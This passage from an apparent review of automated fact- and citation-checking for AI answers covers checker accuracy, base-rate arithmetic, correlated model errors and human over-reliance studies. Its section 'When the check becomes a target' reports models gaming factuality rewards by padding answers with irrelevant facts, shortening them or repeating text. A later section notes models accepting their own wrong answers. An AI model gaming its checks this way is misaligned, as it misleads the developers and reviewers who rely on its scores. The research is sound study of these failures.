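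Without tools, the programming annotators were less accurate than chance because they preferred wrong solutions that GPT-4 had written to correct ones from the original dataset. Findeis and colleagues suspect that models favour text in their own style. Running the code removed that preference.

Tools did not always help. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the annotators with tools reached only about 56%, and all of them scored lower than the detailed prompt without tools. On simple programming tasks, where the best annotators already scored above 97%, tools lowered scores by up to 9 points. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the failures and found that the annotator had picked the wrong tool in 9 and had made the same mistake with and without tools in 18.

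Three people without special expertise also did the factual test. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and picked the better answer in 77% of the rest, or about 63% of all pairs. Checking a long answer fact by fact is tiring, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that people run out of time or attention.

A reviewer can't judge from these figures how far to trust a mark beside a single sentence, because an annotator choosing between two answers needs to find only one of the planted errors. The labelling test by Obeso and colleagues is a better guide because it counted individual names, dates and similar details. In that test, a model with web search made both kinds of mistake.

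### Results with newer models

The benchmark by Shi and colleagues includes newer models, and its search tasks resemble fact-checking because the judge has to decide whether the items a research agent found are correct. In April 2026, web access raised F1 scores on these tasks by 5 to 7 points for GPT-5 mini and by 9 to 19 points for DeepSeek V3.2.

| Judge | Wide searches | Deep searches |
|---|---|---|
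| GPT-5 mini, no tools | 60.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5 mini, with tools | 65.9 | 75.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | 63.7 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with tools | 72.5 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no tools | 72.7 | 81.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro without tools scores almost as high as the best judge with tools. This looks like the pattern that Findeis and colleagues found, in which search helps a strong judge less. On the deep searches, eight of the 13 models scored between 80 and 82 without tools, although they come from six companies and differ a good deal elsewhere. A judge that accepts every item gets an F1 score of 2*p*/(1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of correct items. If about two thirds of the items are correct, that score is about 80. Some of these models may therefore have accepted nearly every item, but this is a guess, because Shi and colleagues don't report false alarms and misses separately in their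 main results.

For the wide searches, a majority vote among six language models decided which items were correct, so those scores partly measure agreement with other models.

More thinking time did not reliably help. Across all the benchmark's tasks, GPT-5 mini with tools scored 72.4 at its low reasoning setting, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high. DeepSeek V3.2 scored about the same with and without extra reasoning. But Shi and colleagues found that judges improved when they could take more steps with their tools. For an assistant with limited time, another search may therefore help more than further reasoning.

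### Numbers, units and dates

Numbers deserve a separate check, because two sentences that differ only in a figure look almost identical to a program that compares meanings. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine three comparisons for each name, quantity or phrase in an answer. One compares the wording with the source, one compares the meaning, and one compares the numbers:

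> consistency = |*N*(*s*) ∩ *N*(*e*)| / |*N*(*s*) ∪ *N*(*e*)|

Here *N*(*s*) is the set of numbers in the answer's text *s*, and *N*(*e*) is the set in the evidence *e*. The formula divides the count of numbers that appear in both by the count that appear in either. Suppose the answer has "from 15% to 10%", and the source has "from 15% to 10% among 6,200 patients". Two of the three numbers appear in both, so the score is 0.67.

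A wrong answer with "from 10% to 15%" would also score 0.67, because the score ignores the order of the numbers. A source about 15 doctors in 10 clinics would score a perfect 1. Jia and colleagues add simple rules to detect contradictions, but in general the assistant has to work out what each number measures before comparing the values.

They also test how robust a match is, for example by removing the best evidence and scoring the claim again. This exposes accidental matches, but it also penalises facts that appear in only one place, as official statistics often do. Their best-known result, an AUC of 0.88, is for text generated by LLaMA2-13B, a model from 2023.

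Once the assistant has the right pair of numbers, it needs a rounding rule to compare them. A stated 14% reasonably covers anything from 13.5% to 14.5%, so 14.3% in the source passes. The assistant should convert units before comparing, since 90 million crowns and 0.09 billion crowns are the same amount. It should also distinguish percentages from percentage points. A fall from 15% to 10% is five percentage points, or one third, so an answer that calls it "a 5% reduction" is wrong.

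Some correct numbers appear in no source because the model calculated them. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026), a test of long analyses of cryptocurrency markets, accepts a citation if the source states the claim or if the claim follows from the cited sources, for instance by arithmetic. An assistant should do the arithmetic with ordinary code, because language models make arithmetic mistakes. The mathematics tool of Findeis and colleagues does this. Its mixed results show the limit of the approach, since code can confirm that 15 minus 10 is 5 but the model must first choose the right calculation.

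Checking the arithmetic won't catch some errors about dates. A ministry's "2019 statistics" may cover 2019, or they may cover 2018 and have been published in 2019. The meaning of a phrase such as "last year" depends on when it was written.

A source can match the number in a claim without supporting the whole claim. The prompt in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* includes an example claim that the Tesla Model 3 "starts at $38,990 in the United States", paired with a source that gives this as the base price of the rear-wheel-drive version. The prompt labels the example "clear" because the price matches exactly, but the source doesn't mention the United States, a date or whether a cheaper version exists. A more careful checker would compare the amount, item, place and date separately, and mark the place and date as unknown.

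### What products check and show

Reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote format citations but don't check whether the sources support the text. The website scite shows whether later papers support or dispute a given paper. But as Haan points out, a widely confirmed paper may still not contain the claim that someone cites it for.

Haan's program has a web page where a user enters a claim and uploads the source. The page shows the label in colour, with the confidence score, the explanation and the passages. Uploading takes effort, but it lets a reviewer with a journal subscription check an article that the program couldn't fetch.

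Google made claim checking widely available in September 2023, when it added a double-check button to its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini. When a user pressed the button after an answer, Bard highlighted some of the sentences. Green meant that Google Search had found similar content, which the user could open through a link. Google cautioned that the linked page was not necessarily the one Bard had used for its answer, so the feature could show support for a sentence without showing where it came from.

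Orange meant either that the search had found content that differed from the sentence or that it had found nothing relevant. A reviewer who saw orange had to open the details to find out whether to correct the sentence or look for a source.

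## What a warning or a clean report is worth

Every check described so far sometimes flags a sound component and sometimes passes a faulty one. How much a reviewer should trust a result depends on how often the check makes each mistake and how common faulty components are.

### The value of a flag

Let *b* be the *base rate*, the share of components of a given kind that are faulty before anyone checks them. Let *d* be the *detection rate*, the share of faulty components that the check flags, and let *f* be the false-alarm rate, the share of sound components that it flags. The probability that a flagged component is faulty is then

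> *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In *CiteAudit*'s sample of real papers, 13.9% of references were invented (*b*). GPT-5.2 flagged 78.4% of those (*d*) and 47.7% of the genuine ones (*f*), so about one flag in five was right. Most reference lists contain a far smaller share of invented references. If the share were one in a hundred, only 1.6% of the flags would be right, and an editor would have to check about 61 flagged references to find one invented one.

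The formula is simpler when written in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a component is faulty by *d*/*f*, which is 1.64 for GPT-5.2. Odds of 1 to 99 become 1.64 to 99, so the editor learns almost nothing from the flag.

The table applies the formula to detection and false-alarm rates from Kim and colleagues. The 2% base rate is their estimate for papers submitted to a conference. The 20% base rate is an assumption for a chatbot's unedited answer.

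| Checker | Faults caught | False alarms | Correct flags at 2% | Correct flags at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 4% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% | 24% |
| Lookup tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for undecided cases | 99% | 4% | 35% | 87% |

(The last row is an upper bound, because Kim and colleagues developed the lookup tool alongside the benchmark.)

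Gemini's flags are more often correct than Opus's, but Gemini misses half of the faults. An editor with thousands of references may accept that, while a clinic manager with two citations would probably prefer Opus, which misses fewer.

The manager also needs the right base rate for errors. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) points out that tests of models in isolation probably overstate the problem in published work, because people remove some errors before publication. The manager has to remove those errors herself, so the higher rate from the isolated tests is the relevant one for her.

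The false-alarm rate can change too. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed a model's rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Opus 4.7's rate on the same set of references was 7% in May 2026 and 15% in September, so a developer who measured it only in May would have been giving reviewers the wrong advice by then.

Flags from the same checker can also be more useful on some subjects than on others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel judged the flags that AI reviewers raised on clean copies of scientific papers. For the leading models combined, the panel found that 30% of the flags about mathematics were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. An assistant should therefore report its record separately for each kind of component.

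### Adding a second check

Suppose CiteAudit's own checker re-examines every reference GPT-5.2 flags, and the editor sees only those that both flag. On the same papers, the ratio *d*/*f* for CiteAudit's checker is 18.4. If the two checkers make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply to about 30. In the CiteAudit sample, 83% of double flags would then be right. If one reference in a hundred were invented, 23% of them would be right.

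CiteAudit's checker alone would reach 75% and 16%, so GPT-5.2 adds little. Requiring both to flag a reference also lowers the share of faulty references caught from 95% to about 75%.

The gain disappears if both checkers raise false alarms on the same references, such as ministry reports that no database lists. In the worst case, GPT-5.2 also flags every sound reference that CiteAudit's checker flags. At a base rate of one in a hundred, a flag from both checkers would then be right 13% of the time, less often than a flag from CiteAudit's checker alone.

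A second check is still useful for clearing real references before anyone sees a warning. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini with web search to recheck 75 citations that a first program had classified as hallucinated, and found that 8 were real. All 75 that the first program had confirmed were also real. Since passes usually outnumber flags, rechecking only the flags takes much less work than running both checks on everything.

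### What a clean report means

Suppose an answer has 20 components and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Suppose also that an assistant can check 12 of the components, and that it misses 10% of the errors among them and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones.

The probability that a component is faulty despite passing is

> *b*(1 − *d*) / (*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)) = 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.931) = 0.53%.

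If all 12 checked components pass, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is about 6%. The chance of an error among the eight unchecked components is still 34%. Together, these give a 38% chance that the answer contains an error.

| Situation | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| Before any check | 64% |
| All 12 checkable components pass | 38% |
| The same, with a check that never misses a fault | 34% |
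| 16 components are checkable and all pass | 25% |

In this example, the developer would gain more by extending the check to four more components than by perfecting the existing check. A component marked "unknown" counts as unchecked, so a report with no flags and five unknowns is worth much less than one with 12 passes.

These figures assume that errors in an answer are independent of each other, and that the check's mistakes are too, but real errors may cluster. Suppose four answers in five are careful, with 2% of their components wrong, and the fifth is careless, with 17% wrong. The average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one error is now 46% before the check and 20% after all 12 pass, because the check would probably have flagged something in a careless answer.

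### One invented reference as evidence about the rest

Because errors cluster, one confirmed fault is also a reason to distrust the answer's other components. In the same example, it raises the probability that the answer is a careless one from 20% to 68%, and the expected error rate in the other components from 5% to 12%. If errors were independent, that rate would stay at 5%.

Invented references cluster in published papers. The 100 that GPTZero found at NeurIPS 2025 were in only 53 papers, whereas a random spread would have put them in about 99. Papers with at least one invented reference had 0.9 others on average, compared with an average of 0.02 invented references across all papers.

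But this clustering arises partly because some authors used a chatbot carelessly while others didn't use one at all. In a chatbot's answer, the same model wrote everything, so the clustering may be weaker. Sakai and colleagues also found that most affected papers contained only a few invented references, so one fake doesn't mean the whole list is worthless.

If Hale and Osei's trial turns out to be invented, the manager should first discard the claims that depend on it, including the drop in missed appointments from 15% to 10%. She should then look up Lindqvist's article herself, even if it passed the check, because the model may have written both citations from memory. The invented trial is weaker evidence against the script, which can fail for different reasons.

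### When the check becomes a target

So far, the check has had no influence on how the model writes. A developer can also use its results to train the model, or to choose the best of several drafts. Some people worry that this pushes errors into the parts of an answer that nobody checks. The argument has five premises:

1. The check covers only some of the qualities that make an answer good.
2. The developer rewards answers that do well on the check.
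3. An answer can do well without being better, for example by making fewer checkable claims, making them vaguer, or adding easy facts that nobody asked for.
4. Such shortcuts are easier for a model to learn than getting difficult facts right.
5. Nothing else in the training or selection penalises them.

If all five hold, the model's score will rise while the answers get worse in ways that the check doesn't measure.

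If this argument is right, training will make the unchecked parts of answers worse than they were before. This is a stronger claim than saying that most remaining errors will be in unchecked parts, which is already true without training. In the example of 20 components, an answer with a clean report has 0.46 errors on average, and 86% of them are in the unchecked components.

Choosing the draft that passes the checks doesn't necessarily make the unchecked parts worse. If errors in the checked and unchecked parts are unrelated, the unchecked parts will be no better or worse. If some drafts are more careful throughout, choosing this way improves the unchecked parts too. They get worse only if drafts tend to pass because they avoid checkable claims or neglect something else.

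Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested several rewards on Llama-3.1-8B. They used VeriScore to count the claims in each answer (*T*) and those that web search supported (*F*). Their full reward was

> *F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ*R*.

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. *R* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer higher than a reference model's answer, and 0 otherwise. Setting the weight λ or μ to zero removes the term it multiplies.

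| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

When the reward ignored relevance, the answers became more factual, but GPT-4o, the judge in the final evaluation, rated them lower. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term removed most of the problem and kept nearly all the gain in precision. This supports the argument's final premise, since the harm depended on whether another part of the reward penalised it.

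Chen and colleagues also write that rewarding factuality alone made answers much shorter and less detailed, but their table shows more supported claims. The "+ 1" in the reward's first term may be one reason for the increase. An answer with one correct claim scores 0.5, while an answer with 50 correct claims and no errors scores 0.98, so even the "precision" reward favours longer answers. Answers did lose detail at an earlier stage, when the model learned from the most precise of ten drafts. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell to 17.5. The new answer format, which included a long chain of reasoning, may have contributed to this drop.

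Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained the same Llama model with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues'. None substantially improved factuality. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37% compared with the original model's 35%, but its answers were one sentence long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average, compared with the original's 12.0. Its training had favoured the short answers that suit quiz questions.

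After training with Chen and colleagues' method, 36% of the model's biographies contained true claims that didn't address the request, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, but their own figures make it doubtful that the training caused the padding, because the untrained model also padded its answers. Ignoring irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision by 7 points and the trained model's by only 4. The test was also limited because it used only a tenth of the method's published training steps.

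Developers often add rewards for overall quality to protect what the fact check doesn't measure. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses a model trained on human preferences and a penalty for excessive length. But a model can learn to exploit an added reward too. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) gave answers that passed an automatic check a bonus for likely wording. The average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the text became repetitive, and the response quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

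These experiments show that rewarding a check can make answers less relevant, shorter or more repetitive. It is plausible that false statements also become more common in the unchecked parts, but the results above don't include a count of them. A developer could test this by having people check a random sample of the components that the assistant can't check, before and after training.

### What the reviewer does with the time

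The main reply to the argument is that fixing checkable errors lets the reviewer concentrate on everything else. Suppose the manager has time to verify ten of the 20 components and makes no mistakes in doing so. Without an assistant, she picks ten at random and corrects any errors, which leaves a 40% chance of an error in the other ten. With an assistant that has passed 12 components, she can verify the remaining eight, and the chance of an error falls to 6%. If she relaxes after the clean report and verifies nothing, the chance is 38%, only slightly below the 40% without an assistant.

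The arithmetic in the reply is correct, but unchecked parts often take longer to verify because there is no convenient record to check them against. The reply also depends on reviewers moving their attention to the unchecked parts, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

Even if the argument is right and errors do move to other components, the answer may still improve overall. Suppose training lowers the error rate of the 12 checkable components from 5% to 1%. The rate in the other eight would have to rise from 5% to 11% for the answer to contain as many errors as before. At that point, all 12 checkable components would pass in 70% of answers instead of 45%, but an answer with a clean report would have a 61% chance of containing an error instead of 38%. An assistant's developer therefore has to measure the value of a clean report again whenever the writer model changes.

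The writer model's ability affects how many of its errors a checker catches, even without such training. In tests that paired 15 writer models with 15 checking models, *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger writers made fewer surface-level errors. The errors that remain are subtler, so a detection rate measured on an older model's answers is probably too high for a newer model's.

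### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A checking assistant built on the writer model may have learned the same errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this with six models that answered questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model wrote each one and with no record of writing its own. After adjusting for how lenient each model was in general, the models were consistently more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

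A clean report is worth less when the checker makes the same errors as the AI that wrote the answer. Suppose 30% of the faults in the 20-component example are errors that the checker would also make, so it passes all of them. It catches 90% of the rest, so its overall detection rate is 63%. After 12 components pass, the chance of an error in the answer is 48%, not 38%. A test with planted errors can miss this problem, because the checker may not make the errors that someone invented for the test.

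Using a different model to check the answer helps only partly. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) lists four ways a checker can be independent of the writer: it doesn't see the conversation that produced the answer, doesn't remember earlier reviews, isn't subordinate to the writer, and is a different model. But even a different model may have learned from the same data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models are more likely to make the same mistakes if they share a developer or an architecture, or if they are each accurate. Stronger models may therefore be better checkers but less independent ones.

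A panel of several models has the same weakness. If any two of *k* models have errors with correlation ρ, the panel carries about as much information as

> *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, making them worth 3.5. They recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes they share before relying on their agreement.

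Looking things up makes a checker more independent, but a model usually still interprets the search results. For instance, the fact-checking tool that Findeis and colleagues tested relies on the language model to judge them.

The page itself can also be the shared source of error. Suppose a health blog misreports Lindqvist's finding as "most patients had forgotten", and the writer model repeats this and cites the blog. Reading the blog is the right way to check *support*, and the claim passes. But if the assistant reads the same blog to check whether the claim is *true*, it is relying on the same source as the writer, however different the two models are. It needs Lindqvist's article, or at least a page that doesn't get its information from the blog. Fetched pages can also contain text written to mislead the checker.

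## What reviewers do with the results

Even an accurate check helps only if the reviewer uses its result well. Reviewers may reject a correct result (*under-reliance*) or follow a wrong one (*over-reliance*). Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both in experiments with hundreds of paid online workers.

### Ten ways to show the same fact-check

Three trained fact-checkers judged each of 1,918 sentences accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict counted as the truth. The sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024.

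The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded the runs with formatting errors, and took the most common verdict. The assistant's *confidence* was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs produced the verdict "accurate", the confidence was 61%.

On the full set, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time. Workers without help were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the majority of several workers decided. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the workers' majority.

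The team therefore gave these 280 sentences to people and let the assistant decide the other 1,638. This raised accuracy on the full set to 89.3%. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the team chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which it measured accuracy.

They then tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it was worse at them than the people were. Of ten groups of about 72 workers, one worked alone. Eight saw different selections from the assistant's output, which consisted of search results, quotations chosen as evidence, reasoning about each claim, verdicts, and a confidence score. The tenth saw a *debate*, two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. The nine groups with help also saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

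| What the workers saw | Right, when the assistant was right | Right, when the assistant was wrong | Right, all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for workers without help, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the other figures in the first row.)

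Evidence helped the workers when the assistant was right and didn't hurt them when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong, the workers did much worse than they would have alone. A verdict with a confidence score also misled them, even without reasoning. A verdict alone had a smaller effect, which fell just short of statistical significance.

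The group given search results without selected quotations scored 68.7%, almost the same as the group without help. The debate group scored lowest, at 64.9%, though not significantly below the group without help. Its workers had at least twice as much text to read as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored it.

The harm from wrong verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The benefit had a p-value of 0.023, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if evidence had no effect. But the team compared nine displays with the same unassisted group, so one such result by chance is not very surprising. The p-value for the harm from verdicts with reasoning was below 0.001.

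Their measure of over-reliance also has a problem. They counted the assistant as wrong when its final verdict was wrong, but the quotations it had found may have been correct and useful. This could explain why evidence did no harm in those cases.

### Practice and pay

The team repeated the evidence condition to collect enough ratings for majority votes, and let workers from earlier rounds take part again. The majority was now right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, and routing combined with evidence reached 91.3% on the full set, compared with 89.3% from the first round. The workers had less practice in the first round, so evidence may not account for all of the improvement.

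A third round supports that suspicion. Workers without help were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round. With routing and majority votes, accuracy on the full set was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so evidence no longer made a meaningful difference. Workers who saw everything, including the verdicts and confidence, were right on 70.0% of the hard sentences, which was worse than workers without help.

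Most reviewers also work without a panel that could outvote them. The published figures imply that if one worker from the second round had judged each hard sentence, accuracy on the full set would have been 88.7% without help and 89.6% with evidence, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone.

In another test, a bonus for accuracy didn't solve the problem of over-reliance. Workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and wrong verdicts that came with reasoning still misled them. Probably the workers were already making an effort, or extra effort wasn't enough to reveal the assistant's mistakes.

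These results may not apply to every reviewer. The workers judged single sentences on subjects they hadn't chosen, and they had no personal stake in the answers. An editor who knows the subject might overrule the assistant more often than they did, and a clinic manager in a hurry might do so less often. The assistant also had to judge whether a sentence was true, which is harder than looking up an address or a DOI.

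### Evidence or a verdict

Earlier work found the same danger in a model's explanations. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, using claims that others had written to fool people. Some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and others saw an explanation by GPT-3.5 based on those paragraphs. Both groups judged about three quarters of the claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claim.

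The averages were similar, but accuracy depended heavily on whether the explanation was right. When it was right, 87% of the judgements by people who read it were correct, compared with 79% for people who read the paragraphs. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 35% and 54%. Quotations from the sources made the explanations convincing to many participants, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

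Si and colleagues tried two remedies. On claims where the explanation was wrong, showing it together with the paragraphs raised accuracy only to 43%, still below showing the paragraphs alone. Showing an argument for each side raised accuracy on those claims to 56%, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the single explanation had been right. When both arguments sounded plausible, people no longer had an easy answer to follow and had no better way to find the right one.

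The two studies allow a rough estimate of when a verdict is worth showing. Let *G* be the accuracy that reviewers gain from seeing a verdict with reasoning, rather than only the evidence, when the assistant is right. Let *L* be the accuracy they lose when it is wrong. The verdict is better on average if the assistant is right more often than

> *L* / (*L* + *G*).

In the study by Si and colleagues, *G* is 8 points and *L* is 19, so the threshold is 70%. GPT-3.5 was above it, at 78% of claims right, and its explanations did slightly better than evidence. In the table from Jain and colleagues, *G* is about 7 and *L* about 19, which gives a threshold of 74%. Their assistant was right on only 60.5% of the hard sentences, and evidence did better than explanations on those.

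So a more accurate assistant makes verdicts more useful on average, but it also makes the reviewer less useful. If the assistant were right 95% of the time and workers responded to its verdicts as they do in the table, the workers would be right about 84% of the time. It would be better to let the assistant decide those cases alone and send people the ones where it is unsure, showing them evidence instead of verdicts. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. A reviewer who most wants to avoid accepting an invented trial should prefer evidence even when verdicts give higher average accuracy.

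More recent work also favours evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked facts that a model had extracted from science articles. The researchers had made 30% of the facts wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had a language model's explanation.

| What the participants saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Facts accepted | Wrong facts caught |
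|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

(The last column follows from the accuracy and acceptance rates.)

People who read explanations missed most of the errors that checking was meant to catch. They still scored well overall because most of the facts were right and they accepted nearly everything. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so someone who looked only at that measure would conclude that explanations save time with little loss of accuracy.

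This test put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers' prompt asked the model to justify each answer, while participants read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought it was correct or not. A checker that actually looked for errors would have misled them less often. Irons and colleagues explain the result using older research on automation, which distinguishes between gathering information for people, which usually helps them, and recommending a decision, which makes them less likely to notice mistakes.

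For lists and summaries, people given the full article were more accurate than those given explanations, and apparently more accurate than those given paragraphs. An assistant that shows a passage should therefore also link to the whole source, especially when the claim sums up several parts of it.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found that CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic model for code, sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it reported fewer of these false bugs than CriticGPT did alone, while catching about as many real ones. Their main contribution was to remove false alarms, and a checking assistant can make that easier by showing the evidence for each flag.

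### Whether assistance saves time

Si and colleagues found that people took 1.01 minutes per claim with an explanation and 2.53 minutes with the paragraphs. Irons and colleagues also found that people made judgements faster with shorter material. But Jain and colleagues found that every form of assistance slowed workers down. Search results alone slowed them most, and evidence also slowed them considerably. In the repeated test with evidence, workers completed 14.8 ratings per paid hour, or about one every four minutes.

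The results probably differ because the participants had different alternatives. Participants in the study by Irons and colleagues had a source in front of them, so a summary saved them some reading. In the study by Jain and colleagues, workers without the assistant could stop after a quick search, so those with the assistant had more to read. Evidence that takes longer to use can still be worth showing if it prevents a mistake, but it fails Gordon and colleagues' test that a tool should save at least as much time as it takes.

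A link check can save the reviewer the time she would have spent opening the page. If she needs to read the page anyway, the check only saves her from opening dead links. If she would never have opened the page, the check saves no time, though it may catch an error she would have missed.

People often seem not to check citations themselves. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let people ask a chatbot any question and recorded whether they checked the citations with their mouse. Participants did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. For ordinary users like these, the main benefit of automatic checks would be catching more errors.

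### Citations and highlights

In the same experiment, answers had zero, one or five citations. For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with links from other people's questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but relevant citations raised trust more. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

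People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the theory that people monitor what they distrust. But people may instead have lost trust because they saw an irrelevant link, and the correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative US sample, found that links and citations increased trust in AI search even when they were wrong or hallucinated.

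But sources can also make people more careful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment that varied whether answers were right and whether they came with explanations or clickable sources. Sources made people more likely to follow right answers and less likely to follow wrong ones, while explanations made them more likely to follow both. These results may differ from those of the other two studies partly because the researchers measured different things. Ding and colleagues asked people how much they trusted an answer, while this experiment looked at whether they relied on it.

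Highlighting doubtful words is a common alternative to citations, but it can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a red background behind the words the model had been less sure of. A second group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the reasoning, a third saw one score for the whole answer, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

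Highlighting words raised people's agreement with the answers from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about six points for both right and wrong answers, and accuracy didn't improve. This may be because people took the unmarked words as approved. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking uncertain passages, warns of this risk. It also warns that uncertainty is lowest when a model confidently repeats the same false claim every time, so the worst errors may stay unmarked.

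Scores on individual steps made people check less and didn't increase agreement. Participants who saw these scores opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web less. The study's separate figures for right and wrong answers are lower, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Participants who saw one score for the whole answer reported searching more often when the answer was wrong (51%) than when it was right (40%). The score may have directed some of their effort to the answers that needed checking, but this group was no more accurate than the others.

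Villavicencio and colleagues found that people could rely on extra information about reliability instead of checking at all, so reviewers may not use the time they save to examine what the assistant can't check. However, the marks in that study showed a model's own uncertainty, and a flag based on a failed lookup might still prompt people to act.

### Marking what passed

An assistant can mark every component it has checked, or only the ones that failed. Marking only failures keeps the page uncluttered, but then readers can't tell whether an unmarked link passed, couldn't be checked, or was never found. If the warning in *SpanUQ* is right, many will assume it passed.

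Marking the items that pass removes that ambiguity, but if a random citation makes an answer seem more trustworthy, a citation with a tick beside it may do so even more. A tick showing that a page exists also gives a reviewer less reason to open the link and check whether the page supports the claim, so she may never find out that it is about something else.

On balance, it seems better to mark passes, but less prominently than failures and with wording that states only what was checked. For example, "Page found" beside the link to the ministry's guidance is safer than a green tick beside the whole sentence.

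### Showing "unknown"

The experiment by Jain and colleagues couldn't test an "unknown" mark, because the assistant rated every sentence either "accurate" or "inaccurate" overall. But the other studies suggest that people interpret missing evidence in different ways if nobody tells them what it means.

In the study by Irons and colleagues, people who saw only three paragraphs accepted 64.7% of the facts, although 70% were correct. The researchers suggest that people tended to reject the answer when the paragraphs weren't enough to decide. One participant in the study by Si and colleagues did the opposite. This person found only a couple of Bee Gees tours in the paragraphs but still accepted a false claim that the band went on tour eleven times.

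A separate mark can prevent some of these guesses, especially if it gives a reason and a next step. For the citation of Lindqvist, the assistant might write "Not found in three databases that cover few Norland journals; try the journal's website".

Too many unknowns can annoy reviewers, particularly for links to academic publishers that block programs. The assistant could group those links under one notice, such as "Four publishers' sites refused our requests", but it should still keep a small mark beside each link.

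### Before or after the first judgement

A reviewer who sees a verdict first may never form her own opinion. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance. This takes longer, and people may resent having to answer twice.

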